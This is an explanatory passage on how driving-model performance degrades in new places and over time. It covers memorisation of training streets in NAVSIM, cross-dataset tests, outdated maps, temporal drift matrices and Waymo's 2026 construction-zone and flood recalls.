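Drivers also behave differently from place to place. De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, notes that traffic on German motorways is faster and less dense than on American ones. Overtaking on the right is also very rare in German data because the rules discourage it. Weather and signs vary too, as the examples of the wet city and the Chinese traffic sign show. Data from a new place often come from a different team with its own cameras,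 units and sampling rate, so a model may fail because of how the data were recorded rather than because of the roads.

### Familiar streets in the test set

Suppose the company records 1,000 drives in the dry city and picks 800 at random for training and 200 for testing. No drive is in both sets, which avoids the near-identical images that Abrecht and colleagues warned about. But the cars use the same main roads every day, so almost every test drive passes places that the training drives also passed. The test measures how the model handles new traffic on familiar streets and reveals little about how it handles unfamiliar ones.

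*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) measured the geographic overlap between training and test scenes in two public datasets. nuScenes contains 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds each, covering only about 5 km² of Boston and Singapore. About 86% of its test scenes lie within 5 m of a training scene, compared with 42% for Argoverse 2, which covers six American cities.

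The researchers then redrew the splits so that training and test scenes came from different parts of the same cities, and retrained models that predict lane markings, road edges and crossings from sensor data. The accuracy of one model, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Leaving out whole cities or districts lowered its average accuracy further, to about 21 on nuScenes and 46 on Argoverse 2.

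Another result from Lilja and colleagues is difficult to explain without memorisation, even if the new test is also harder. They trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from nuScenes drives, which gave it more pictures of the same streets. This raised its accuracy by up to 24.9 points with the original split, where the test used those streets, but by at most 0.7 points when the training and test areas were separate.

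Planning, like mapping, gets worse in new places. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, a 2026 paper mainly about adapting models in operation, reports results for a version of the end-to-end model SparseDrive trained only on Boston data. Its planned positions differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.61 m in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore. The model had probably seen some of the Boston test streets in training, so the comparison mixes the effect of new streets with that of a new city. *CityGen* (2026) proposes a test in the opposite direction, training on all the Singapore scenes and testing on all the Boston scenes.

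### New streets in NAVSIM

The standard benchmark for end-to-end models is now NAVSIM. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, designed it as a middle ground between open-loop and closed-loop tests. A model receives sensor data from one moment of a real drive and plans the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along this plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

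PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × Q.

NC falls if the car causes a collision, DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and Q is a weighted average of ratings for time to collision, progress and comfort. Because the score multiplies these terms, a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero however good it is otherwise.

The recordings come from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1 lie within 4 m of a training scene. Discarding these scenes would have left very few for testing, so they divided each city into regions and assigned each region to training, validation or testing. Every set includes all four cities and some rare layouts, such as roundabouts and drop-off zones. Only 0.2% of the new test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene.

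They trained four models on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use only cameras. The fourth, Ego-MLP, plans using only the car's own motion and past path, so it cannot recognise a place.

Poh and colleagues also tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, because the two splits have different test sets. Neither version was trained on these scenes. The original split's training data may have included other drives on the same streets, but the geographic split's did not. The table gives the PDMS of each version.

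| Model | Own test set, original split | Own test set, geographic split | Change | Same scenes, original split | Same scenes, geographic split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.7 | 85.6 | −2.1 | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| LTF | 80.7 | 80.4 | −0.3 | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.1 | 91.7 | −1.4 | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.9 | 67.2 | +2.3 | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

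On the same scenes, the three models with sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points, while Ego-MLP lost 1.5. Ego-MLP's loss cannot come from failing to recognise a street, so it gives a rough idea of the effect of other differences between the two training sets.

Much of this loss doesn't show up on the separate test sets because the new one appears to be easier. Ego-MLP scored 2.3 points higher on it, although it did slightly worse on the shared scenes. The mix of cities also changed, and Las Vegas supplied 56% of the new test set, up from 34% of the old one. Using shared scenes instead of separate test sets makes every model's result 2.0 to 4.0 points worse (3.8 for Ego-MLP), as expected if the new test set were easier for all of them.

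If the original training data were simply better, the models trained on them should do better everywhere. To check this, Poh and colleagues separated the shared scenes according to whether a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 m in roughly the same direction. One had done so in 6,769 scenes, and there the gap between the two versions of DiffusionDrive was 6.9 points. In the other 1,172 scenes, it was 0.7, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Weighting the two figures by the number of scenes gives the overall gap:

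0.852 × 6.9 + 0.148 × 0.7 ≈ 6.0.

For DrivoR, the gap was 4.0 points at visited places and 0.3 at unvisited ones. For LTF, it was 5.0 at visited places and −2.8 at unvisited ones, where the version trained on the geographic split did better. That advantage came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. Singapore accounts for 739 of the 1,172 unvisited scenes and Las Vegas for only 41, so there is less evidence about unvisited places in the American cities. However, DiffusionDrive and LTF also had significantly larger gaps at visited places than at unvisited ones within Boston and within Pittsburgh.

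Poh and colleagues also looked at scenes that only the original version of DiffusionDrive was trained on. Its advantage there was about 7 points, almost the same as at places that were in its training data only from another drive, so training on the same street helped nearly as much as training on the exact scene.

Most of the six-point loss, on a 100-point scale, came from scenes where the models failed completely and scored zero. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 5.4% of the shared scenes when trained on the original split and in 10.6% when trained on the geographic one. For DrivoR, the share rose from 2.7% to 5.5%. In the remaining scenes, no model's average fell by more than 1.4 points.

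Almost half of DiffusionDrive's gap came from plans that left the road by at least half a metre, while about half of DrivoR's came from smaller departures. NAVSIM scores a single plan, but a real car replans many times in four seconds and might correct some of these errors. The zeros therefore show that the models plan worse on new streets, but not how often they would crash.

The four models ranked in the same order on both splits, but the gaps between their scores changed. On the shared scenes, DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3 points, while DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 to 4.2. A company using the original benchmark to choose a model would therefore partly be comparing how much each one gains from familiar streets.

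### Roads outside the camera view

DiffusionDrive and LTF also predict a map of the area around the car. About 65% of the mapped area is invisible to the car at any moment because it is outside the camera images or behind something. Poh and colleagues scored the predictions by dividing the area where they overlap with the true map by the total area that the predictions and the true map cover together, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

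With the original split, DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 for road in view and 0.65 for road out of view. For lane centre lines, it scored slightly higher out of view (0.35) than in view (0.32). With the geographic split, its road scores fell to 0.54 in view and 0.48 out of view, and its centre-line scores fell to 0.13 in view and 0.10 out of view.

A model can guess some of the hidden road, since roads usually continue beyond the edge of a picture, and that may be how the geographic version reached 0.48. But guessing does not explain why the original version predicted hidden road as well as visible road. Earlier frames don't explain it either, because both models use only the current one. In one scene, the original versions correctly drew an intersection that no camera showed.

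In a few places, the original versions even reproduced gaps in the official map where the camera images appeared to show drivable road. If the road had changed since the training drives, reproducing the old layout could lead to a wrong plan.

Training that rewards accurate maps does not seem to be the only reason the models depend on familiar streets. Poh and colleagues removed this part of the training and repeated the comparison with one run of each model. The gap between the splits was almost unchanged for DiffusionDrive, at 5.5 points, and widened from 3.5 to 5.8 points for LTF. DrivoR's score also depended on familiar streets, although it has no map training.

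They found a similar effect with SparseDrive on nuScenes, using the split by Lilja and colleagues. SparseDrive's mapping accuracy fell from 55.1 to 22.3, and its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. They did not report a comparison on shared scenes for nuScenes, so some of the change may come from differences between the test sets.

Memorizing streets is not a fault in itself. If a company's robotaxis will only ever use the streets in its training data, a test on those streets is relevant, at least until they change. If the company plans to expand to other districts, it needs to test on whole districts left out of the training data, and if it plans to enter a new city, it needs to do the same with whole cities.

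### Leaving out Pittsburgh

Three months before Poh and colleagues' paper, *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for high scores, but it also contains strong evidence that knowledge of a place can produce such scores. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same location. This information described the road and how busy it tended to be, but could not include the traffic present in the test. DrivoR scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1 with these memories, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither.

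The same substitution worked much less well in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with longer routes in the CARLA simulator, where the driving score was 34.7 with memories and 61.0 with cameras. NAVSIM starts each test with the car already moving, and Löwens and colleagues note that this motion often reveals what the human driver was about to do. For example, if the car is already braking, a model with a memory of a crosswalk ahead can just keep braking. In Bench2Drive, the car starts from rest, and its decisions affect the situations it faces later.

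This still left open whether an ordinary camera-based model relies on memorized roads or infers the road layout from the current images. Löwens and colleagues trained DrivoR without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it on Pittsburgh scenes. It scored 42.7, while the version trained on all four cities scored 39.0. They repeated the experiment in Bench2Drive, leaving two simulated towns out of training, and the driving score was almost the same (61.2 without the towns and 61.0 with them). Removing these places from the training data should have lowered the scores if the models had relied on memorized streets.

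The Pittsburgh test used NAVSIMv2, which has two stages. The model first plans from a recorded scene, then from artificial images that show the surroundings from other positions, some of them off the recorded path. The final score combines both stages and adds measures such as lane keeping and obedience to traffic lights, so it is not comparable with PDMS.

Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF, but tested them only on recorded scenes. On the Pittsburgh scenes in NAVSIMv1, leaving the city out of training lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 10.8 points, LTF's by 10.6, and Ego-MLP's by 3.3. In the other cities, all three lost less than one point. On the recorded Pittsburgh scenes from the first stage of NAVSIMv2, DiffusionDrive and LTF lost 19.4 and 15.9 points on the extended score.

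These results strongly suggest that memorisation matters on recorded scenes. They do not explain why Löwens and colleagues found no drop, because the two experiments differed in several ways. Poh and colleagues did not run DrivoR without Pittsburgh, so the choice of model may explain part of the difference. It probably does not explain all of it, since DrivoR lost 9.1 points at visited places in Pittsburgh when they trained it on the geographic split.

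The artificial images are another possible explanation, because a model may gain less from remembering a street when it sees that street from an unusual position or in a visibly flawed image. Poh and colleagues did not run the second stage, and they leave open whether memorisation affects its scores. The training data may also have differed, since Löwens and colleagues report that about 80% of the training scenes remained after they removed Pittsburgh, whereas Poh and colleagues kept 91%. Löwens and colleagues also give a single score for each version without an interval, so chance may account for some of the 3.7-point difference. Training DrivoR several times with and without Pittsburgh, and reporting the two stages separately, could resolve much of this.

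It is also unclear how much harder a new city is than a new street. In the geographic split, other parts of Pittsburgh remained in the training data, yet DiffusionDrive lost 16.1 points at visited places in the city and LTF lost 7.7. When the whole city was left out of training, they lost 10.8 and 10.6 points, respectively. The two experiments used different scenes, but they show no consistent extra loss in a new city, possibly because the remaining training data included two other American cities. Scores could fall further in a city unlike any in the training data.

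### When the whole dataset changes

Testing a model on a different dataset, rather than on a new split of the same one, does not always test it in a new place. *SV-WAM* (2026) trained driving models on NAVSIM and tested them on nuScenes without further training. Both datasets contain drives in Boston and Singapore, so the test checks whether the models work with a different recording setup but cannot show that they work in new cities.

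The opposite problem arises when so many things change that nobody can tell which one caused a failure. De Candido compared HighD, the German drone recordings described earlier, with NGSIM, which contains American highway recordings. Both could fit the same design domain, such as daytime driving on a highway with clear lane markings. He trained ten kinds of neural network to predict from three seconds of traffic whether a vehicle would stay in its lane or move left or right, and roughly how soon.

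Almost all the networks trained on HighD were more than 95% accurate on other HighD data, but all of them were less than 35% accurate on NGSIM. When networks trained on NGSIM were tested on HighD, their accuracy fell by only 25% on average, but they were not very accurate to begin with. Dataset size may explain some of this difference. After De Candido balanced the datasets so that each manoeuvre was equally common, NGSIM had 1,500 examples and HighD had 6,822.

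De Candido had already removed several differences that had nothing to do with driving. He converted NGSIM's imperial units to metric and reduced HighD's 25 measurements a second to match NGSIM's 10. He also balanced the manoeuvres to remove a label shift, since left lane changes were less common than right ones in HighD but about three times as common as right ones in NGSIM. Even then, another neural network identified which dataset an example came from with 97% accuracy. When he split one dataset in two and repeated the test, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

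The remaining differences include speed, traffic density, driving style and the way each team tracked vehicles. The experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed, so the fall from 95% to 35% doesn't measure how differently Germans and Americans drive. The experiment does show that a model can work on one dataset and perform far worse on another, even when both fit the same written design domain.

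The Russian technology company Yandex tried to build such differences into a benchmark. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced 600,000 driving scenes from six places. Models had to predict how other vehicles would move over five seconds. They were trained on scenes from Moscow in dry weather, and the main test compared their predictions for new Moscow scenes with those for scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Their average position error, counting only the best of up to five predictions, was 24% to 31% higher in the new cities.

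Yandex's fleet collected all the data, so the comparison avoids some of the problems with HighD and NGSIM. But the scenes from the new cities also included rain and snow, which Malinin and colleagues had removed from the Moscow data, so the increase reflects both place and weather. The models' uncertainty scores were also barely better than chance at separating the shifted scenes from the familiar ones, so they gave little warning of unfamiliar conditions.

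### Diverse data or more data?

A company preparing for a new city has to decide whether to collect more data where it already drives or to add data from elsewhere. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, argues for adding other places. His model receives the positions, speeds and headings of a car and the 20 road users nearest to it. From the first 30 time steps of a scenario, it predicts its own internal description of the next 20. The "surprise score" is the prediction error,

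s = (1/d) ‖z_pred − z_target‖²,

where z_pred is the predicted description, z_target is the one the model produces after receiving the later steps, and d is the number of values in each.

Jaiswal trained one version on 63,000 scenarios from nuPlan, the dataset behind NAVSIM, and another on 63,000 drawn at random from nuPlan and Argoverse 2 combined. On new scenarios from Argoverse 2, the average surprise was 0.273 for the nuPlan version and 0.228 for the mixed one, which is 16.5% lower. A version trained on 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios scored 0.264. He concludes that geographic diversity helped more than volume.

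The comparison between the two smaller versions doesn't establish this, because the mixed training data closely resembled the test data. The combined pool held about 63,000 scenarios from nuPlan and 200,000 from Argoverse 2, so about three quarters of the mixed sample came from Argoverse 2, the dataset that supplied the test. The nuPlan version was trained on none of that dataset. The mixed version could have done better simply because it was trained on the same kind of recordings from the same cities.

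The model does not use camera images, so similar images cannot directly explain the result. But the sensors and software behind each dataset affect how smoothly vehicles appear to move and how far away the system can detect them. The labels "one geography" and "two geographies" are also misleading, because nuPlan alone covers four cities in two countries.

The version trained only on Argoverse 2 is the main evidence against this explanation. It matched the test format completely and had more data than the mixed version, yet scored worse. But this result comes from a single run that became unstable during training, and Jaiswal says it is not a robust finding. The version trained on all 263,000 scenarios scored 0.236, slightly worse than the mixed version with 63,000, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

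The surprise scores are also hard to compare across versions, because each version learns its own internal description, and the values in one may be smaller than in another. Halving all of a version's internal values would cut its surprise score by three quarters without improving its predictions. Jaiswal does not report a correction for this.

Even a reliable surprise score would not measure driving safety, because the model does not plan a route or control a car, and the experiment did not count collisions or departures from the road. Diversity may well help, but a fairer test would train versions of the model on equal numbers of scenarios from either one city or several, all within the same dataset. Each version would then drive a simulated car in a city absent from all the training data.

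## Roads and traffic that change over time

A robotaxi company that never leaves its first city still meets new conditions, because the city changes. Crews close lanes overnight, winter comes, and the council repaints junctions and changes speed limits. The company needs data from later dates to find out how long a test result stays valid on streets its cars already use. Testing on streets or cities left out of training doesn't show this.

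### How fast conditions change

The speed of a change determines which remedies are fast enough. Suppose the company needs six weeks to collect and label new recordings, then retrain, test and release its model. That is fast enough for a new type of delivery scooter that spreads through the city over a year, but too slow for a lane closure that lasts from ten at night until five in the morning. The car has to handle that closure using what it learned from other closures, or someone has to send it the details of this one.

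The table sorts some common changes by how quickly they happen. Its entries apply to software that receives only current sensor data, without a map, the date or a list of local rules.

| Change | Time scale | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| A police officer overrides a traffic light | Minutes | Covariate shift while the officer is in view, concept drift if something hides the officer |
| Cones close a lane | Hours to weeks | Covariate shift |
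| Water covers a road | Hours | Covariate shift |
| Low sun, snow and bare trees | Months, recurring | Covariate shift |
| New vehicle types and new sign designs | Months to years | Covariate shift towards situations missing from old data |
| A new traffic law without new signs | Overnight, usually with notice | Concept drift |
| A camera lens gets scratched or cloudy | Months to years | Mostly covariate shift |
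| A camera slips out of alignment | Sudden or gradual | Concept drift |

In the last row, the right response to an image can change even though the traffic has not. If a camera turns by one degree, an object 50 m ahead appears almost 0.9 m to one side of its true position. An image that used to mean "cyclist beside the lane" can then mean "cyclist in the lane".

A road closure can be a distribution shift for one stretch of freeway but not for the whole network. Suppose a city has 1,000 stretches of freeway, each closed on 2% of nights. Any one stretch is closed about seven nights a year, and its traffic changes abruptly each time. Across the network, though, about 20 stretches are closed on a typical night throughout the year. The fleet can therefore collect plenty of evidence about closures in general, even though it can't record a particular closure before it happens.

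Seasons are easier to plan for because they recur, but a year of recordings contains only one winter. If that winter was mild, the company may have millions of winter images and still know little about a harsh one. As with the correlated driving logs discussed earlier, there are far fewer independent observations than images.

### When a stored map goes out of date

Many automated driving systems carry a high-definition map, which records features such as lane edges, crossings and stop lines much more precisely than an ordinary navigation map. The car compares its sensor readings with the map to work out its position. It also uses the map to plan for parts of the road its sensors cannot yet detect.

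The map is also a dataset, and it describes the road as it was on the day of the survey. Suppose a survey car records a street, annotators draw its lanes, and the company sends the resulting map to its fleet. A month later, a road crew moves the lane lines a metre to the left. The next robotaxi's camera detects lines that don't match its map. If the car follows the map, it drives across the new line. It should follow the camera in this case, but a car that always did so couldn't rely on the map when glare or rain hides a line.

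A simple model shows how quickly small errors add up. Let λ be the average number of times a stretch of road changes each year, and let τ be the time between map updates in years. None of the map is out of date just after an update, and a share of about λτ is out of date just before the next one, as long as λτ is small. The average share is therefore

q ≈ λτ/2.

If each stretch changes once in 50 years and the company updates its map every six months, the chance q that the map is wrong for a given stretch is 0.02 × 0.5/2 = 0.5%. If changes on different stretches are independent, the chance of at least one map error on a trip over 100 stretches is then 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%. With daily updates, it falls to about 0.3%.

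The formula applies to lasting changes, such as new lane lines. A map updated daily at noon would miss a lane closure that starts at ten in the evening and ends at five in the morning. If the company built the noon update from the night's recordings, the map could show the lane as closed after it had reopened. Temporary changes need to be added to the map quickly and given an expiry time.

In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) introduced the first dataset for detecting places where a map no longer matches the road. They searched thousands of hours of fleet driving, collected over more than nine months in six North American cities, and released about 1,000 recordings, around 200 of which show real changes to lane layout or pedestrian crossings. The dataset is now part of Argoverse 2.

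Real changes were too rare to train on, so Lambert and Hays made artificial ones. They left the sensor data unchanged and edited the map, for instance by deleting a crossing that was visible in the camera images. Models trained on these edited maps could also detect real changes. The dataset shows that maps do become wrong within months and that software can sometimes detect this, but it does not show how often a car meets an outdated map, because Lambert and Hays deliberately searched for changes.

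That choice matters for anyone who uses such a dataset to validate a detector. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at 90% of changed places and 2% of unchanged ones. In a test set where 20% of places have changed, about 92% of its alarms are correct:

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8) ≈ 0.92.

On roads where only 0.5% of places have changed, the same calculation gives 18%, so more than four in five alarms are false even though the detector is just as good. This is a label shift. A car that slowed down at every alarm would usually do so where nothing had changed.

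Doing without a stored map doesn't necessarily avoid the problem of outdated maps. Poh and colleagues found that a camera-based model can memorise the streets it was trained on, which in effect stores a map in its parameters. Engineers can correct a lane in an ordinary map within hours, but a trained model has no such entry to correct, and they may not know which streets it has memorised.

### The temporal drift matrix

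To measure how a model's performance changes over time, engineers can divide their data into periods, train a new version at the end of each one, and test every version on every period. The scores form a temporal drift matrix, in which entry M_ij is the score of the version trained on data through period i and tested on data from period j.

Suppose the company does this with a detector for closed lanes and records the percentage of closures each version detects. These numbers are invented.

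| Trained through | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 | Tested on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 90 | 84 | 72 |
| 2025 | 89 | 91 | 80 |
| 2026 | 88 | 90 | 86 |

The 2024 version falls from 90 on its own year to 72 on 2026, a loss of 18 points. Some of that loss has nothing to do with age, since even the version trained on 2026 data reaches only 86 on that year. The closures of 2026 may simply be harder to see. The loss can be split into two parts:

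M_ii − M_ij = (M_ii − M_jj) + (M_jj − M_ij).

Here the first part, 90 − 86 = 4 points, reflects the harder test. The second, 86 − 72 = 14 points, is what the company loses by using the old version instead of the new one. Poh and colleagues needed a shared set of scenes for the same reason.

The 14 points still reflect two effects, because the 2026 version has both newer data and more data than the 2024 version. To measure the effect of newer data alone, the company would have to train each version on the same amount of data, for example by using only the latest 10,000 closures. It should also keep the test streets out of every training set, so that a new version cannot do better just by memorising this year's streets.

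Entries above the diagonal come closest to performance after release, when a model trained on past data has to handle newer data. If the company pooled all three years and split the recordings at random, it would train and test on the same years and get scores closer to those on the diagonal. For 2025 and 2026, the diagonal entries average 88.5 and the one-year-old versions average 82, a 6.5-point drop that a random split would hide.

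Entries below the diagonal show how much performance a model has lost on older data. The 2026 version detects 88% of the closures from 2024, compared with 90% for the 2024 version. This loss may not matter if the old closures used barriers that no longer exist, but it matters more if the change was seasonal and the old conditions will return. One-year periods average over the seasons, so a company needs a matrix with shorter periods to measure how a model trained on summer data performs in winter.

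### Thin evidence for driving models

General evidence suggests models often get worse with time. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) collected five timestamped datasets: yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research papers. They trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data. Performance was on average 20% lower than on data from the training period, and none of the 13 methods they tried closed the gap.

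Photographs of everyday objects also change over time. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) uses images from 2004 to 2014 and arranges its results in a matrix like the one above. Lin and colleagues found that the usual practice of drawing training and test images from the same period inflates results. They recommend testing on images taken soon after the training period instead.

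Neither benchmark tests driving, so the 20% is not an estimate for robotaxis. A hospital's patients and a newspaper's topics may change much faster than the way pedestrians look. But a small loss in accuracy can matter far more in driving than in sorting headlines.

There is little published evidence of this kind for driving models. The Oxford RobotCar dataset, which Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues (2017) describe in *1 Year, 1000 km*, is one suitable source of recordings. They drove the same route through central Oxford about twice a week on average from May 2014 to December 2015, in many kinds of weather and through roadworks. But the dataset covers less than two years, and they designed it mainly for research on mapping and on working out a vehicle's position. It doesn't test whether a modern planner trained in one year drives safely in the next.

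The driving benchmarks in the previous section hold out streets, cities or whole datasets. A convincing test over time would keep the route, sensors and amount of training data fixed for several years and change only the dates. It would also have to be closed-loop to measure driving rather than perception. Until someone runs such a test, the best public evidence on how changing roads affect a deployed system comes from incidents.

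### Waymo's flood and freeway recalls

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs robotaxis in 15 American cities. Waymo recalled its driving system several times in 2026. It owns the cars, so a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive. It must also explain the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety.

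In the first case, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a section of a 40 mph road that was flooded too deeply to drive through. As Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 systems, covering the fifth and sixth generations of its software and hardware, and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

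The freeway problem began in the same month, when six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described these zones as pre-planned and said that the cars had not recognised the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' detection of closures.

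On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. It covered all 3,871 fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver. None of the 13 events in April and May caused a collision or an injury, as Transport Topics reported in *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

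In the version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised better software and new operating procedures but gave few details. According to the July version, Waymo made its software better at recognizing construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be inside one. It also changed its operating procedures to identify planned closures sooner and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

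Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the next day, a car on Highway 280 tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

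Waymo released another update on 6 November, meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones on 9 November. These are separate from the three cars near Burlingame four days earlier.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, effective 11 November. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, cited repeated entries into construction zones where people were working. He said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events, as KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. It does not apply to ordinary streets or other states, but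 Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets, as Potter described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new freeway recall (26E086) covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers reported on 30 November that there was still no final fix. Waymo said the eleven autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

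Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall by 6 November. The case resembles the first row of the table of changes. An officer's signal to stop still applies when a passing van hides the officer, so the right response depends on what the car saw a few seconds earlier as well as on the current image.

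### Missing data, a changed road or wrong priorities?

These recalls have at least three possible explanations, and not all of them involve a bad dataset. Waymo's data may have contained too few floods and closures, the road may have changed after Waymo last recorded it, or the software may have had information about the hazard but still taken the wrong action.

A simple decision rule shows why the car's behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that the road ahead is impassable. Let C be the cost of driving into an impassable road, and let c be the cost of stopping for a passable one. The car should stop if

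p × C > (1 − p) × c.

If C is 100 times c, the car stops whenever p is above about 1%. If C is only ten times c, it stops when p is above about 9%. Suppose the designers set C at ten times c when 100 would have been right, and the car keeps driving because it estimates p at 5%. A car with the right ratio would also keep driving if it estimated p at 0.5% when the true figure was 5%. The first car fails because of the ratio its designers chose and the second because of a poor estimate, perhaps for lack of data, but both drive into the water. Waymo has not described its software in these terms, and the real system is surely more complicated, but it would be just as unclear from the outcome which fault was responsible.

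The flood is the strongest evidence for wrong priorities as a cause of failure. Waymo told NHTSA that the car had detected potentially impassable water, so the problem was not simply that it had never learned what a flood looks like. But the car may have misjudged the depth because it had too few examples of deep water. A camera shows the water's surface but not its depth, and slowing down is a sensible response to a shallow puddle. If Waymo trained its planner on recorded driving, the priorities may also have come from data.

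The Phoenix entries fit a failure of recognition better, because Waymo said that the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs. The roads had also changed since earlier drives. The closures were planned, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away. But an outdated map cannot be the whole explanation, because a car that recognised the signs at the ramp would not have needed the map.

Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to its cars giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report to NHTSA does not divide the seven events between these causes, and the box for the cause of the defect is blank. The remedy does not help separate the causes either, because Waymo improved recognition, priorities and information about planned closures at the same time.

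The defect behind the autumn recall seems closer to a recognition problem. Wilkins quotes a description of it as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, though this wording covers both seeing a closed lane and deciding what to do about it. He attributes the words to California's Department of Motor Vehicles but links to Waymo's filing with NHTSA.

A model can fail to recognize a hazard even if its training data included examples. Two of the models in *Fail2Drive* had trained on construction sites but failed at ones without the usual cones or warning sign. Waymo's cars may likewise have trained on thousands of closures but learned to rely on features that these ones lacked. Missing data is also a plausible explanation, since Waymo extended its service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025, according to the Associated Press. But none of the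 filings describes the training data, so the recalls do not prove a fault in the dataset.

Waymo's engineers could test the explanations by first checking the company's logs to see whether the software had marked the lane as closed before each car entered it. They could then rerun the event in a simulator with the closure marked correctly. If the car still drove in, there would be a problem with how it makes decisions. If it stayed out, they could restore what the car originally perceived and add only the planned closure to the map, to see whether an up-to-date map would have kept the car out. To show that missing training data was to blame, they would also have to retrain the model on more closures and find that it then avoided closures it had not trained on.

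### Counting entries after an update

The incidents from April to November include at least 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones. Five happened on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 24 entries may represent far fewer independent failures.

This affects how to interpret the entries of 9 November, three days after the update. The eight entries in the 37 days to 6 November average 0.65 every three days. If entries were independent and the rate had stayed the same, the chance of three or more in the next three days would be only about 3%, which might suggest that the update made things worse. But if the three cars of 9 November met one closure, and the three near Burlingame (if they are among the eight) also met one closure, then there were six occasions in the 37 days,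 and the chance of at least one more in three days is about 38%. The update did not end the problem, but the count cannot show whether it helped.

Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of closures that the cars handled correctly. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the autumn entries came from worse driving, more roadworks or more freeway trips. A record of crashes would not have revealed the problem either, since Waymo reported no collisions in any of the 24 entries.

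Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA is examining whether a late 2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Stopped school buses are a long-standing, regular part of traffic, so an update can fail to fix a problem even when the situation stays the same.

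## Reusing test results and road miles when conditions change

A company that has run robotaxis for several years has to decide how much of its record of miles and crashes still applies when it releases new software or opens in another city. Discarding the record wastes years of evidence, but treating the old miles as if the cars had driven them in the new conditions can make the cars look much safer than they are.

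### How many miles without a failure?

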